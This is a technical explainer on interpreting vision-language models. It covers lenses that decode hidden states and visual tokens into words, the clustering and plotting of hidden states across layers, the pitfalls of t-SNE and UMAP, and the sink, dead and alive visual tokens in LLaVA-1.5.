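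Li and colleagues also report that attributes such as "fur" and "yellow" appear before object names across the layers of the vision encoder, not those of the language model. They cut the encoder off after a chosen layer, passed that layer's output through the projector and decoded it at layer 25 of the language model. In 50 images, attribute words peaked at about encoder layer 15 of 24, then gave way to object names. The researchers acknowledge that some of the change may reflect a mismatch, because the projector had never been trained on output from those earlier encoder layers.

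Within the language model, the layer at which the logit lens first decodes visual tokens into meaningful words varies by object. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) decoded five visual tokens from each of three objects. Tokens on a hat and a bowl decoded to the objects' names in the earliest layers, and to "red" and "glass" in later ones. Tokens on a plate were uninformative until the middle layers.

The maps also vary between models. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, found that maps locating a named object were often poor in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They fine-tuned the model with an extra penalty that raised the probability of "cat" at patches showing a cat and lowered it elsewhere. This made the maps much sharper but barely changed how well the model answered questions about images. A blurred map is therefore weak evidence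 that a model has failed to recognise an object.

### What LatentLens found in 15 models

Krojer and colleagues compared all three lenses on the same patches in 15 models. They built nine of the models by pairing three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the projector, using detailed captions, so the language models had learned from text alone. The other six were released models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5-7B.

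The reference vectors came from 2.99 million captions in Visual Genome, a dataset of short descriptions of image regions. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers stored up to 20 hidden states at each of eight layers.

They then sampled 100 patches and took the five closest words from each lens at each layer they tested. GPT-5 was given the picture with the patch and its eight neighbours outlined, and judged whether at least one word was related to that region. A word counted if it named something visible there, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

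Averaged over all models and layers, LatentLens made 68% of visual tokens interpretable, compared with 32% for input-embedding lookup and 24% for the logit lens. Some matches will fit by chance. The judge accepted about 12% of LatentLens's results for one projector after 100 of its 12,000 training steps, when the projector had learned very little, which gives a rough baseline for chance matches.

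The lenses differed most in the early layers. With LatentLens, about 60% to 85% of visual tokens were interpretable at nearly every layer of the nine custom models, starting with the input. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% were interpretable in the early layers of all nine models. In the models based on OLMo, that share then rose to 60% to 80% at layers 24 and 30.

Input-embedding lookup made 34% to 62% of visual tokens interpretable with OLMo, but fewer than 20% with Qwen2. This difference between language models may help explain why Kim and colleagues found mostly unrelated fragments of code near the visual tokens in their model, while Fan and colleagues recovered object names in the early and middle layers of several models. Fan and colleagues also used a lenient test, counting an object as found if its name was among the five closest words to any visual token. In LLaVA-1.5, this gives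 each name 2,880 chances to appear.

The kinds of words that LatentLens returned changed little with depth. In the custom models, roughly 65% to 75% of the accepted words named something visible in the patch, in both early and late layers. Colour words fell from 5–6% of matches in early layers to about 3% in late ones. This is evidence against the idea that the language model gradually assembles objects from colours and textures, at least when its weights stay frozen.

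In one custom model, OLMo with CLIP, replacing the three-layer projector with a single matrix changed the share of interpretable visual tokens by only 0.2 percentage points. Training on one-sentence captions lowered the share by 2.5 points. Training the model to say only whether an object was at the "top" or "bottom" of the picture lowered it by 34.2 points, and the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". Visual tokens apparently become word-like because the projector learns to support descriptions, and even short descriptions are enough.

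### Why visual tokens at the input resemble text from the middle layers

LatentLens also shows which layer each matching text state came from. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input most often matched text states from around layers 8 to 16, rather than the earliest layers. They call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap. With OLMo and SigLIP, most matches at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16, no matter which layer the visual token came from.

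A likely reason is that visual tokens enter the language model with context already built in, because image patches exchange information in the vision encoder. Text tokens do not. The word "bank" enters as the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank", and attention must add the context. In the custom models, a text token's cosine similarity to its own input vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while a visual token's often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

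Fan and colleagues found a related pattern in vector lengths. They distinguish sink, dead and alive visual tokens, where alive tokens are those that carry image-specific information. The alive tokens had lengths typical of the middle layers.

The layer numbers are approximate because Krojer and colleagues stored text states only at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and at two layers near the end. A visual token matched to layer 8 could have its true closest match anywhere between layers 4 and 16. All six released models showed a similar leap, but in Qwen2-VL-7B it reached only layer 4. That model's developers had also trained its language model on images, and its visual tokens changed far more with depth, with their similarity to their input vectors falling from 0.96 to 0.10.

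### Why the logit lens makes meaning look late

The logit lens measures which word a state favours as the next output, which can differ from what the state represents. As *interpreting GPT* explains, a text model turns the token at position *i* into a prediction of the token at position *i*+1, and the decoded states almost never look like the input.

Pictures of printed text show the difference clearly. In OLMo with CLIP, Krojer and colleagues found a visual token for which LatentLens returned "couch", the word printed there, while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word. At some other positions, the logit lens returned the actual next word in the printed text. A researcher using only the logit lens could conclude that the model had failed to read "couch", even though the prediction of "potato" suggests that it had succeeded.

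An image patch showing fur has no next word to predict, and ordinary training gives no label for the prediction at its position. The logit lens still returns a token there, which may be "fur" or "bear" but may just as easily be "in" or a comma.

A second possible cause is that early layers represent information in different directions from those the output matrix uses. Belrose and colleagues found such drift between layers in text models, along with a systematic bias in the logit lens towards certain words. They proposed a correction in 2023, the tuned lens:

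score(*w*) = *u*(*w*) · norm(*A*(*ℓ*) *h* + *b*(*ℓ*))

For each layer *ℓ*, training adjusts a matrix *A*(*ℓ*) and a vector *b*(*ℓ*) to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the final layer's. In text models with up to 20 billion parameters, this method predicted the final output much better than the logit lens.

If different directions were the main problem with visual tokens, the tuned lens should help there too. Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million visual tokens from four of their models. The table gives the share of interpretable tokens, averaged over layers:

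| Model | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo with CLIP | 72.3% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 74.3% | 10.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 77.4% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 62.3% | 7.1% | 8.9% |

The tuned lens helped slightly in one model and did worse in three. This fits the first explanation, because a tuned lens learns to reproduce the final layer's prediction, and at a visual token that prediction is often a poor description of the patch. But some of the failure may be due to poorly trained lenses, since with OLMo and CLIP the tuned lens improved results in early layers but lowered them by 31 to 44 points in late ones.

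The Jacobian lens, a newer method, takes the remaining layers into account. It estimates how a small change in a hidden state would alter the model's final states, both at the same position and at later ones. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that the resulting ranking of words again comes from an inner product:

score(*w*) = *d*(*w*, *ℓ*) · *h*

The reference *d*(*w*, *ℓ*) is the output vector for *w*, carried back through the remaining layers to layer *ℓ*, so each word has a different reference at every layer. For images, *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) counts only effects on the final states of text positions. This suits visual tokens because the model never uses its prediction at an image patch.

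Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, compared the two lenses in GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters, which they kept frozen while training a small projector to supply it with images. In a picture of a dog on grass, the logit lens returned "grass" for the dog patches in early layers and "dog" only in the middle layers. The Jacobian lens returned "dog" from layer 12 of 78. A linear probe trained to separate the object from the background scored 0.96 at the projector's output, where chance is 0.5, and the language model's layers together raised this score by at most 0.03. Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from the vision side and the language model translates them into its own vocabulary.

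### How much weight LatentLens can bear

LatentLens can only return words from its captions. About 45% to 50% of its matches were nouns, which Krojer and colleagues say may partly reflect Visual Genome's focus on objects. They also expect less meaningful results for specialised scientific images, which the captions cover poorly. The number of captions matters less. In a test on three models, 67.3% of tokens were interpretable with 1% of the captions, compared with 71.6% with all of them.

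Every visual token has a closest match, even when nothing in the collection is very close to it. At layer 16, several models had one group of tokens whose best match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to 0.2, and another group at around 0.35 to 0.4. Retraining a projector from a different random start also changed about half of the five closest matches, though the new words usually had similar meanings.

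The judge's rules allowed a word to count even if it described another part of the picture, so 68% is a generous estimate. The comparison between the three lenses is more reliable than that figure, because the same rules applied to all of them.

Visual tokens can also be interpretable without being useful. In models with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, they were about as interpretable as in the other models, but the captions averaged 4.4 on a 10-point scale, compared with 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP.

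LatentLens worked less well in some larger models. Only 33% to 35% of visual tokens were interpretable in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, compared with 55% to 62% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Size alone does not explain the difference, because 78% were interpretable in Molmo-72B.

A later method suggests that the lens was at fault in LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, looked for attention heads that transcribe printed words. Disabling the 10% of heads most involved destroyed the ability to transcribe. When the researchers forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model output "feathers", so the heads could put more than printed text into words. The researchers combined the heads' weights into one matrix *L* and applied the logit lens to the result:

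score(*w*) = *u*(*w*) · norm(*L h*)

This verbalization lens returned meaningful words from the input onward. Under the same kind of AI judge, it beat LatentLens by an average of 40.5 points across layers in LLaVA-NeXT-34B and performed about equally well in the other models tested. It was less precise about location. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the patches it marked as containing an object had an overlap score of only 0.19 out of 1 with the object's true region, slightly above the logit lens's 0.16.

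Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words LatentLens finds affect a model's output. Feucht and colleagues tested this for their own lens by replacing one concept with another in the hidden states of visual tokens. After one edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described a picture of an ant as "an iPod resting on a green plant stem". This is direct evidence that the model uses some of the word-like content in its visual tokens, although the researchers made these edits only in Qwen3-VL models.

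## Grouping and plotting hidden states layer by layer

A lens translates one hidden state at a time into words. Researchers can also cluster or plot many hidden states together to see which inputs the model represents similarly at each layer. They label the groups only afterwards, by working out what the members of each group have in common.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a position, such as the last position or the point where the model writes a particular word.
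2. Run the model on hundreds or thousands of inputs and record the hidden state at that position after every layer.
3. Normalise the states, so that a few very large numbers do not dominate the distances between them.
4. At each layer separately, sort the states into clusters or reduce them to two dimensions for a plot.
5. Compare the groups with known labels, such as the object in a photograph or the answer to a question.

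The choice of inputs limits which groups a plot can show. The hidden states for a set of dog photographs may split by breed, colour or background, but they cannot show whether the model separates dogs from planes.

### Two ways to find clusters

In k-means clustering, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm places *k* centres among the states, assigns each state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its states, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns *k* clusters even if the states don't form separate groups. It also tends to produce compact, rounded clusters, so it may split a long, thin group in two.

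Density-peak clustering finds crowded regions and doesn't require choosing their number in advance. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that first estimates the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the states vary locally. Points along a bent wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the wire twists through 4,096-dimensional space, and points on a crumpled sheet have an intrinsic dimension of 2.

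The estimate comes from distances between neighbours. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a radius *r* grows roughly as *r* to the power *d*. To take in twice as many neighbours, the radius must therefore grow by a factor of about

*r*(2*k*) / *r*(*k*) ≈ 2^(1/*d*)

To enclose twice as many neighbours, the radius around a state has to double if the states lie along a line, but grow by only 7% if they fill 10 dimensions. Doimo and colleagues calculated the ratio between the distances to each state's 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours, then found the dimension that best fitted these ratios.

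The algorithm then estimates the density around each state from the volume of a ball that reaches its 16th neighbour. It calculates that volume in the intrinsic dimension, not in all 4,096 dimensions. A state with a higher density than its neighbours becomes a peak, and every other state joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour with a higher density. If the dip in density between two peaks is shallow enough to be due to chance, the algorithm merges them. The density estimate is the weak point because it needs many more samples as the dimension rises. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work that found it reliable up to about 15 to 20 dimensions.

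### Scoring clusters against labels

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well clusters agree with labels by looking at pairs of items. Suppose an algorithm sorts three dogs and three cats into the clusters {dog, dog, dog, cat} and {cat, cat}. Six items make 15 pairs, and the clusters and labels can agree about a pair in two ways:

- **Same cluster and same animal:** three pairs of dogs and one pair of cats, or 4 pairs.
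- **Different clusters and different animals:** each of the three dogs paired with each of the two cats in the other cluster, or 6 pairs.

They agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, but some agreement would occur by chance. The clusters put 7 pairs together and the labels put 6 together, so random sorting into clusters of the same sizes would produce 7 × 6 / 15 = 2.8 agreements of the first kind. It would produce 8 × 9 / 15 = 4.8 of the second, for a total of 7.6. The ARI subtracts this from both the actual and the highest possible agreement:

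ARI = (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) ≈ 0.32

Misplacing one cat out of six animals lowers the ARI from 1 to 0.32. A single error matters far less in larger samples, but an ARI of 0.3 can still reflect a clear pattern.

The silhouette score needs no clustering algorithm. For each item, *a* is the average distance to the other members of its own group, and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

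*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

If a dog lies at an average distance of 1 from the other dogs and 3 from the cats, its score is (3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67. A dataset's score is the average over its items. With animal labels as the groups, a score near 0 means dogs are about as far from other dogs as from cats.

### What a flat plot distorts

Plotting hidden states requires reducing thousands of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by projecting the states onto the direction in which they vary most and the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation. PCA can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so a gap in the plot reflects a real gap. However, groups that differ only in a third direction will overlap. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gives an example in which PCA merges distinct clusters into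 a uniform mass. Hidden states are prone to this. *Isotropy Cliffs* (Coskun, Rottach and colleagues, 2026) reports that at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, a text model, even the ten leading directions together held only 33% of the variance.

The most popular alternative, t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. For each state *i*, it turns the distance *d*(*i*, *j*) to every other state into a probability that *j* is a neighbour:

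*p*(*j* | *i*) = exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)² / 2*σ*(*i*)²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*(*i*, *k*)² / 2*σ*(*i*)²)

The sum in the denominator covers all the other states. The algorithm sets the width *σ*(*i*) separately for each state so that all states have about the same effective number of neighbours. This number is a setting called perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. The algorithm then moves points in the plane until their closeness there matches these probabilities as well as possible.

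The adjustable width makes cluster sizes in the plot meaningless. In a crowded region, *σ* shrinks and the plot spreads the points out, while in a sparse region it grows and the plot pulls them together. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two looked about the same size. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. When they plotted three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another, some perplexity settings showed the difference and others drew all three at equal distances. With 200 points per cluster instead of 50, none of the settings they tried showed the distances well. At a perplexity of 2, random noise formed convincing clumps.

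Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, identified a deeper problem in the formula, which is that adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. It multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−*C* / 2*σ*(*i*)²), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same.

Suppose states in the same group are 1 apart and states in different groups are 3 apart. The squared distances are 1 and 9, and the silhouette score is 0.67. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,009, or distances of 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score falls to 0.004, so the groups barely differ, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters. Large variation of each state's own, unrelated to its group, has a similar effect because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring such variation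 can help filter out noise, but a reader cannot tell from the plot whether the original groups were far apart or almost indistinguishable.

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show at any setting they tried. Bergam and colleagues made clusters disappear from the plot by adding a few points in the middle of the data, which became the nearest neighbours of most other points. When they added 220 such points to a set of 2,225 news articles that a language model had converted into vectors, the plot's silhouette score for the articles' topics halved.

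UMAP links each state to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points in the plane to preserve those links. It is newer than t-SNE but shares many of its problems. In Bergam and colleagues' tests, UMAP also drew similar clusters for a real dataset and for an altered version with almost no separation, although adding a single point disturbed UMAP's plot less than t-SNE's.

t-SNE and UMAP remain useful for finding neighbours and spotting possible clusters. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence on which tasks suit each method. They concluded that both are unsuitable for judging distances, cluster density or how well labelled classes separate, and recommended PCA and similar methods for those tasks. They consider t-SNE suitable for finding outliers, but Bergam and colleagues proved that it cannot show how extreme an outlier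 is and found that it often draws distant points inside a cluster.

### Why plots of different layers do not line up

In t-SNE plots, the position and tightness of a group are weak evidence of how hidden states change between layers, though researchers often compare layers this way. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) points out that t-SNE results depend on chance and that any rotation of a plot is equally valid. The dogs could therefore appear on the left at layer 5 and on the right at layer 20 even if the hidden states had not changed. t-SNE also evens out densities, which may be why the dogs form a tighter clump at layer 20.

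*VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an early tool for exploring multimodal models, plots image and text tokens in a separate t-SNE space for each layer. A user can find that an image patch showing plants lies near the word "plants" at layer 11, which is a reasonable use of t-SNE. But because each layer has its own space, the user cannot measure how far the patch and the word have moved since layer 10.

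It is safer to calculate a number from the full hidden states at each layer, such as ARI or the silhouette score, and compare the numbers across layers. Another option is neighbourhood overlap, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one set of states to another. Rotating or uniformly stretching either set doesn't change the overlap, because it depends only on which inputs are neighbours.

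### Question subjects early, answer letters late

Doimo and colleagues applied density-peak clustering to text-only models, where the change between layers is unusually clear. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and four options per question, A to D. They kept at most 200 questions per subject, 9,181 in total, and recorded the hidden state at the last position, which the model uses to produce the answer letter. Each question had two labels, its subject and its correct letter, so they could plot an ARI curve for each label and see which one the clusters matched more closely at each layer.

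In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the clusters in early layers corresponded to subjects. When the prompt included five solved examples, the ARI for subjects reached 0.82 around layers 3 and 4. At layer 4, 75 of the 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their states from one subject, and clusters for related subjects, such as medicine and biology, lay near each other. Without examples, the ARI stayed below 0.27.

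Repeated examples may explain part of this difference. MMLU provides only five examples per subject, so if each question came with examples from its own subject, as is usual with this test, all the questions in a subject shared the same five. Their hidden states could form a cluster because most of the prompt was the same, even if the model had not identified what the new question was about. The ARI without examples avoids this problem and still shows some grouping by subject.

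With examples in the prompt, the number of clusters fell from between 60 and 70 to between 10 and 20 around layer 17. The intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 near the input to a peak of 14 to 21 around layer 16, depending on the examples and training, then dropped sharply over the next three layers. The other models showed a similar abrupt change in the number of clusters, though Llama-2-7B had no peak in intrinsic dimension. For the fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the peak of 21 is slightly above the range in which density estimates are reliable, so the clusters found near the abrupt change may be less accurate.

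Doimo and colleagues produced that version by training the model on about 1,400 questions. In its later layers, the clusters followed the answer letters with an ARI of about 0.25. The fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached about 0.45. Both scores are well below 0.82, but the models' mistakes limit how high they can go. A model that answers 65% of questions correctly, with its errors spread evenly over the other letters, would get an ARI of about 0.28 even if its clusters matched its own answers perfectly. At 78.5% accuracy, the limit would be about 0.51. Both fine-tuned models came close to these limits.

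The unmodified Llama-3-8B, given five examples, was about as accurate as the fine-tuned version (65.1% against 64.8%), yet the ARI for answers stayed below 0.05 in its late layers. A model can answer correctly without forming distinct clusters, as long as each state falls on the right side of a boundary. When the model is unsure, many states can lie close to that boundary. A linear probe could then detect the answer even though a clustering algorithm would miss it.

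### How abruptly answer clusters appear

Coskun and colleagues looked more closely at the change between adjacent layers. They studied five text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, again at the last position, using multiple-choice questions from four tests. Their main measure, IsoScore, is 1 when the states vary equally in all directions and near 0 when a few directions account for most of the variation. IsoScore rose slowly through the early layers and then dropped suddenly, which they call an isotropy cliff. At the same depth, the states formed groups by answer letter.

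The table compares the layer before the drop with the layer after it on ARC-Easy, a school science test, with four examples in the prompt. The last column gives the accuracy of answers decoded directly from each layer.

| Model | Layers | Silhouette | ARI | Decoded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 to 27 | −0.02 to 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 26% to 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 to 24 | 0.02 to 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.88 | 33% to 96% |
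| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 to 17 | 0.00 to 0.11 | 0.25 to 0.62 | 47% to 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 to 15 | −0.01 to 0.07 | 0.08 to 0.39 | 29% to 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 18 to 19 | 0.04 to 0.10 | 0.31 to 0.61 | 58% to 78% |

After the jump, the ARI is often high, but the silhouette scores remain low. An algorithm can sort the states by answer, even though states with different answers are only slightly farther apart than states with the same answer. The t-SNE plots from another test show distinct clusters for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, so they probably make the separation look stronger than it is.

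In Llama-3.1-8B, the jump falls at the same depth as the break that Doimo and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. But the ARI of 0.62 with examples in the prompt seems to contradict their result of less than 0.05. One likely reason is that the questions were easier. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 87% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly with this prompt, so fewer of its states would have been near a boundary. The clustering method matters too, because Coskun and colleagues set the number of clusters to four for k-means, while density-peak clustering was not given a number.

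Their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, support the first explanation. Most models answered fewer than 40% of its questions correctly, and isotropy hardly dropped or even rose slightly. Across all tests, prompt formats and numbers of examples, steeper drops went with higher accuracy (rank correlation −0.84, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation). Part of this correlation may reflect how hard the questions were, since the hardest test had the lowest accuracy and no steep drop.

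The clusters match the letter the model is about to give more closely than they match the correct letter. On OpenBookQA, another science test, the ARI in Qwen3-8B after the jump was 0.94 for the model's own answers and 0.65 for the correct answers.

To test whether the cliff matters for the answer, Coskun and colleagues removed the ten leading principal components from the states just after it. The clusters disappeared, and accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 78.9% to 41.0% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 71.6% to 45.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing ten components one layer earlier lowered accuracy by only about 2 points in both models. Qwen3-8B lost just 3 points when the components were removed after the cliff, because its clusters formed again about four layers later. Most of these models therefore depend on something in those ten directions. But the directions held 43% to 73% of the variance after the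 cliff and probably included the answer itself, so the loss of accuracy does not show that the models depend on the uneven shape of the cloud.

The change may also be more gradual than it appears in the table. The researchers chose each pair of layers partly by eye, looking for the largest shift, and acknowledge that the transition can span several layers. Mistral-7B already had an ARI of 0.31 before its jump.

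### Taking apart the hidden state for "dog"

Clustering puts each state in one group, but a photograph can show a dog that is small, black and running. Concept dictionaries allow for this by describing each state as a mixture of concepts. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, applied the idea to models that write captions for images.

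Their main model, DePALM, feeds ten visual tokens into a frozen language model with 32 layers. For the word "dog", the researchers selected 3,693 images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contained the word. They recorded the hidden state at the position where the model first produced "dog" and placed these states side by side as the columns of a matrix *Z*. They then looked for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to it:

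*Z* ≈ *U V*

Each of the 20 columns of *U* is a concept, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each column of *V* lists how much of every concept goes into one image's state. For example, a state might be 0.8 times a "black" concept plus 0.5 times a "long hair" concept. The method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, does not allow negative amounts and penalises large ones, so most images use only a few concepts. K-means and PCA are special cases of the same formula. In K-means, each image uses exactly one concept. In PCA, the concepts are perpendicular and the amounts can be negative.

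To interpret a concept, Parekh and colleagues looked at the images that activated it most strongly and applied the logit lens to its vector. The concepts for "dog" included black dogs, brown dogs, puppies, long hair, running, dogs with cats, and hot dogs. With their method, two concepts shared 9% of their words on average, compared with 50% for k-means. PCA concepts shared almost no words, but their words fitted new images less well.

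Some concepts were more specific than others. The researchers checked the test images that strongly activated four of the concepts. All the images for "hot dog" fitted the label, as did 93% of those for "black dog", but only half of those for "bulldog" did, because that concept also responded to toy dogs. The 20 concepts are also an incomplete description. Parekh and colleagues chose that number because it cut the reconstruction error by at least half, which can leave much of the variation unexplained.

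They then repeated the analysis at every layer for "dog" and "cat", using CLIP to score how well each concept's words matched its images. In early layers, the words matched no better than random ones. The match improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25. The images already formed sensible groups in earlier layers, but the words attached to those groups were still wrong.

The rise at layers 20 to 25 therefore marks where the output matrix can map the concepts to words, not where the concepts form. This limit of the logit lens also affects visual tokens.

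The early groups may also come from the preceding word in the caption rather than directly from the image. At the position where the model produces "dog", its input is the previous word it wrote. If that word is "black", the hidden state contains "black" from the first layer, and images of black dogs will group together even if the model takes nothing more from the image. Comparing only captions with the same preceding word would show how much the image adds at each layer.

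Parekh and colleagues also tested LLaVA-1.5 but report results only for layer 31. The concepts were similarly varied. For "dog", the match between new images and the words of their strongest concept scored 0.595, compared with 0.537 for random words and 0.777 for human captions. They suggest using the tuned lens to improve the translation into words. It should suit these states better than it suits visual tokens, because the model uses these states to predict a word.

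## How visual tokens group among themselves and relative to text

Fan and colleagues grouped the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B before the language model's first layer had processed them. About 40% of the tokens were nearly the same for every image, while the other 60% carried the information specific to each image.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

The method requires choosing a similarity threshold rather than a number of clusters. It takes one visual token as an anchor and groups it with every token in the same image whose cosine similarity to the anchor is at least 0.9 (an angle of up to about 26 degrees). In photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the largest cluster held about 30% of an image's tokens, or roughly 170 of 576. The centres of these largest clusters were nearly the same across photographs, with an average cosine similarity above 0.98. Thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95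 gave similar results.

Fan and colleagues call the members of this large cluster "dead tokens". Their closest vocabulary entries are punctuation and word fragments. They change little from layer to layer and receive less than 8% of the attention from text to the image. They form late in the vision encoder, around layer 21 of 24.

Sink tokens, roughly another tenth of the total, also look alike in every image. Some have unusually long vectors in the encoder's last layer. Others attract a lot of attention inside the language model, although they carry little content. A common explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. The feed-forward network in layer 2 turns the hidden states of these tokens towards that of the marker that begins every prompt, which is also a sink in text models.

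The remaining tokens are called alive, whether or not they name something in the picture. Input-embedding lookup matched only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's labelled box to the object's name at the input. The share rose to about 10% by layer 7 and then levelled off.

LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same type of encoder, shows the same clusters. But Fan and colleagues found no such repetition in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. The 40% figure therefore applies to LLaVA-1.5 and probably to its CLIP encoder, and newer models may waste far fewer tokens.

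### Removing each group

If sink and dead tokens carry no useful information, removing them at the input should not lower performance. Fan and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks in four groups: general questions, reading text, locating a described object, and resisting hallucination. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Tokens removed | General | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
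|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many alive tokens, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

The control in the last row shows that losing 30% of its visual tokens can hurt the model, although the loss on general questions is only 1.5 points. Removing dead tokens even improved the model's ability to locate objects, by 3.4 to 4.0 points on each of the three test sets.

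Once the sinks were gone, the attention they had received went to sinks in the system prompt, which fits the view that sinks absorb spare attention. The encoder's sinks are over 99% similar across images, so they can't hold much information about any one image, although other researchers have suggested that they store a summary of the whole image.

### Skipping the layers' work on visual tokens

Fan and colleagues then asked what the language model's layers contribute to the alive tokens. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which either attention or the feed-forward networks added nothing at visual positions, while text could still attend to those positions. In other versions, the visual tokens entered the language model only at a later layer.

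| Version | General | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| No attention at visual positions | 58.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 48.3 |
| No feed-forward at visual positions | 57.8 | 35.4 | 50.6 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| Entry at layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 53.2 |
| Entry at layer 5 | 58.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 53.3 |
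| Entry at layer 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| Entry at layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.9 |
| Entry at layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 | 51.3 |

Removing attention between visual tokens lowered scores for locating objects the most, by 16.8 points. Scores for reading text fell by 1.5 points in both versions, and resistance to hallucination improved slightly. Finding "the cup left of the plate" plausibly requires patches to exchange information about position, while naming a cup may not. Fan and colleagues' detailed results list the two versions the other way round, which leaves some doubt about which sublayer matters, but their written explanation agrees with the table above.

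Delaying entry did much less damage. With entry at layer 5, the average score was slightly higher than in the ordinary model, and with entry at layer 10 it was 1.4 points lower. Even with entry at layer 10, the model located objects far better than it did with no attention at visual positions, so most of the exchange between patches needed to locate objects can happen after that layer.

Some losses don't show in the averages. On the perception benchmark MME, the score fell from 1,507 to 1,442 when visual tokens entered at layer 5 and to 1,391 when they entered at layer 10, while some other general benchmarks improved. These models were newly trained, so their projectors and later layers could adapt to the change. The results therefore show that a model can be trained to work without early visual processing, but not that the ordinary model makes no use of it.

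The share of visual tokens that matched object names was about the same at entry whether the tokens entered at the start or at layer 10. It then rose over a wider range of layers in the late-entry models. This is some evidence that visual tokens need some layers to become more word-like by this measure, but that later layers can replace the skipped ones.

### Why early layers barely turn visual tokens

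Fan and colleagues suggest that early layers have little effect because visual tokens are much longer vectors than text tokens. An update of length 10 at right angles to a vector of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees. The same update turns a vector of length 100 by less than 6 degrees, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.995 between the old and new vectors.

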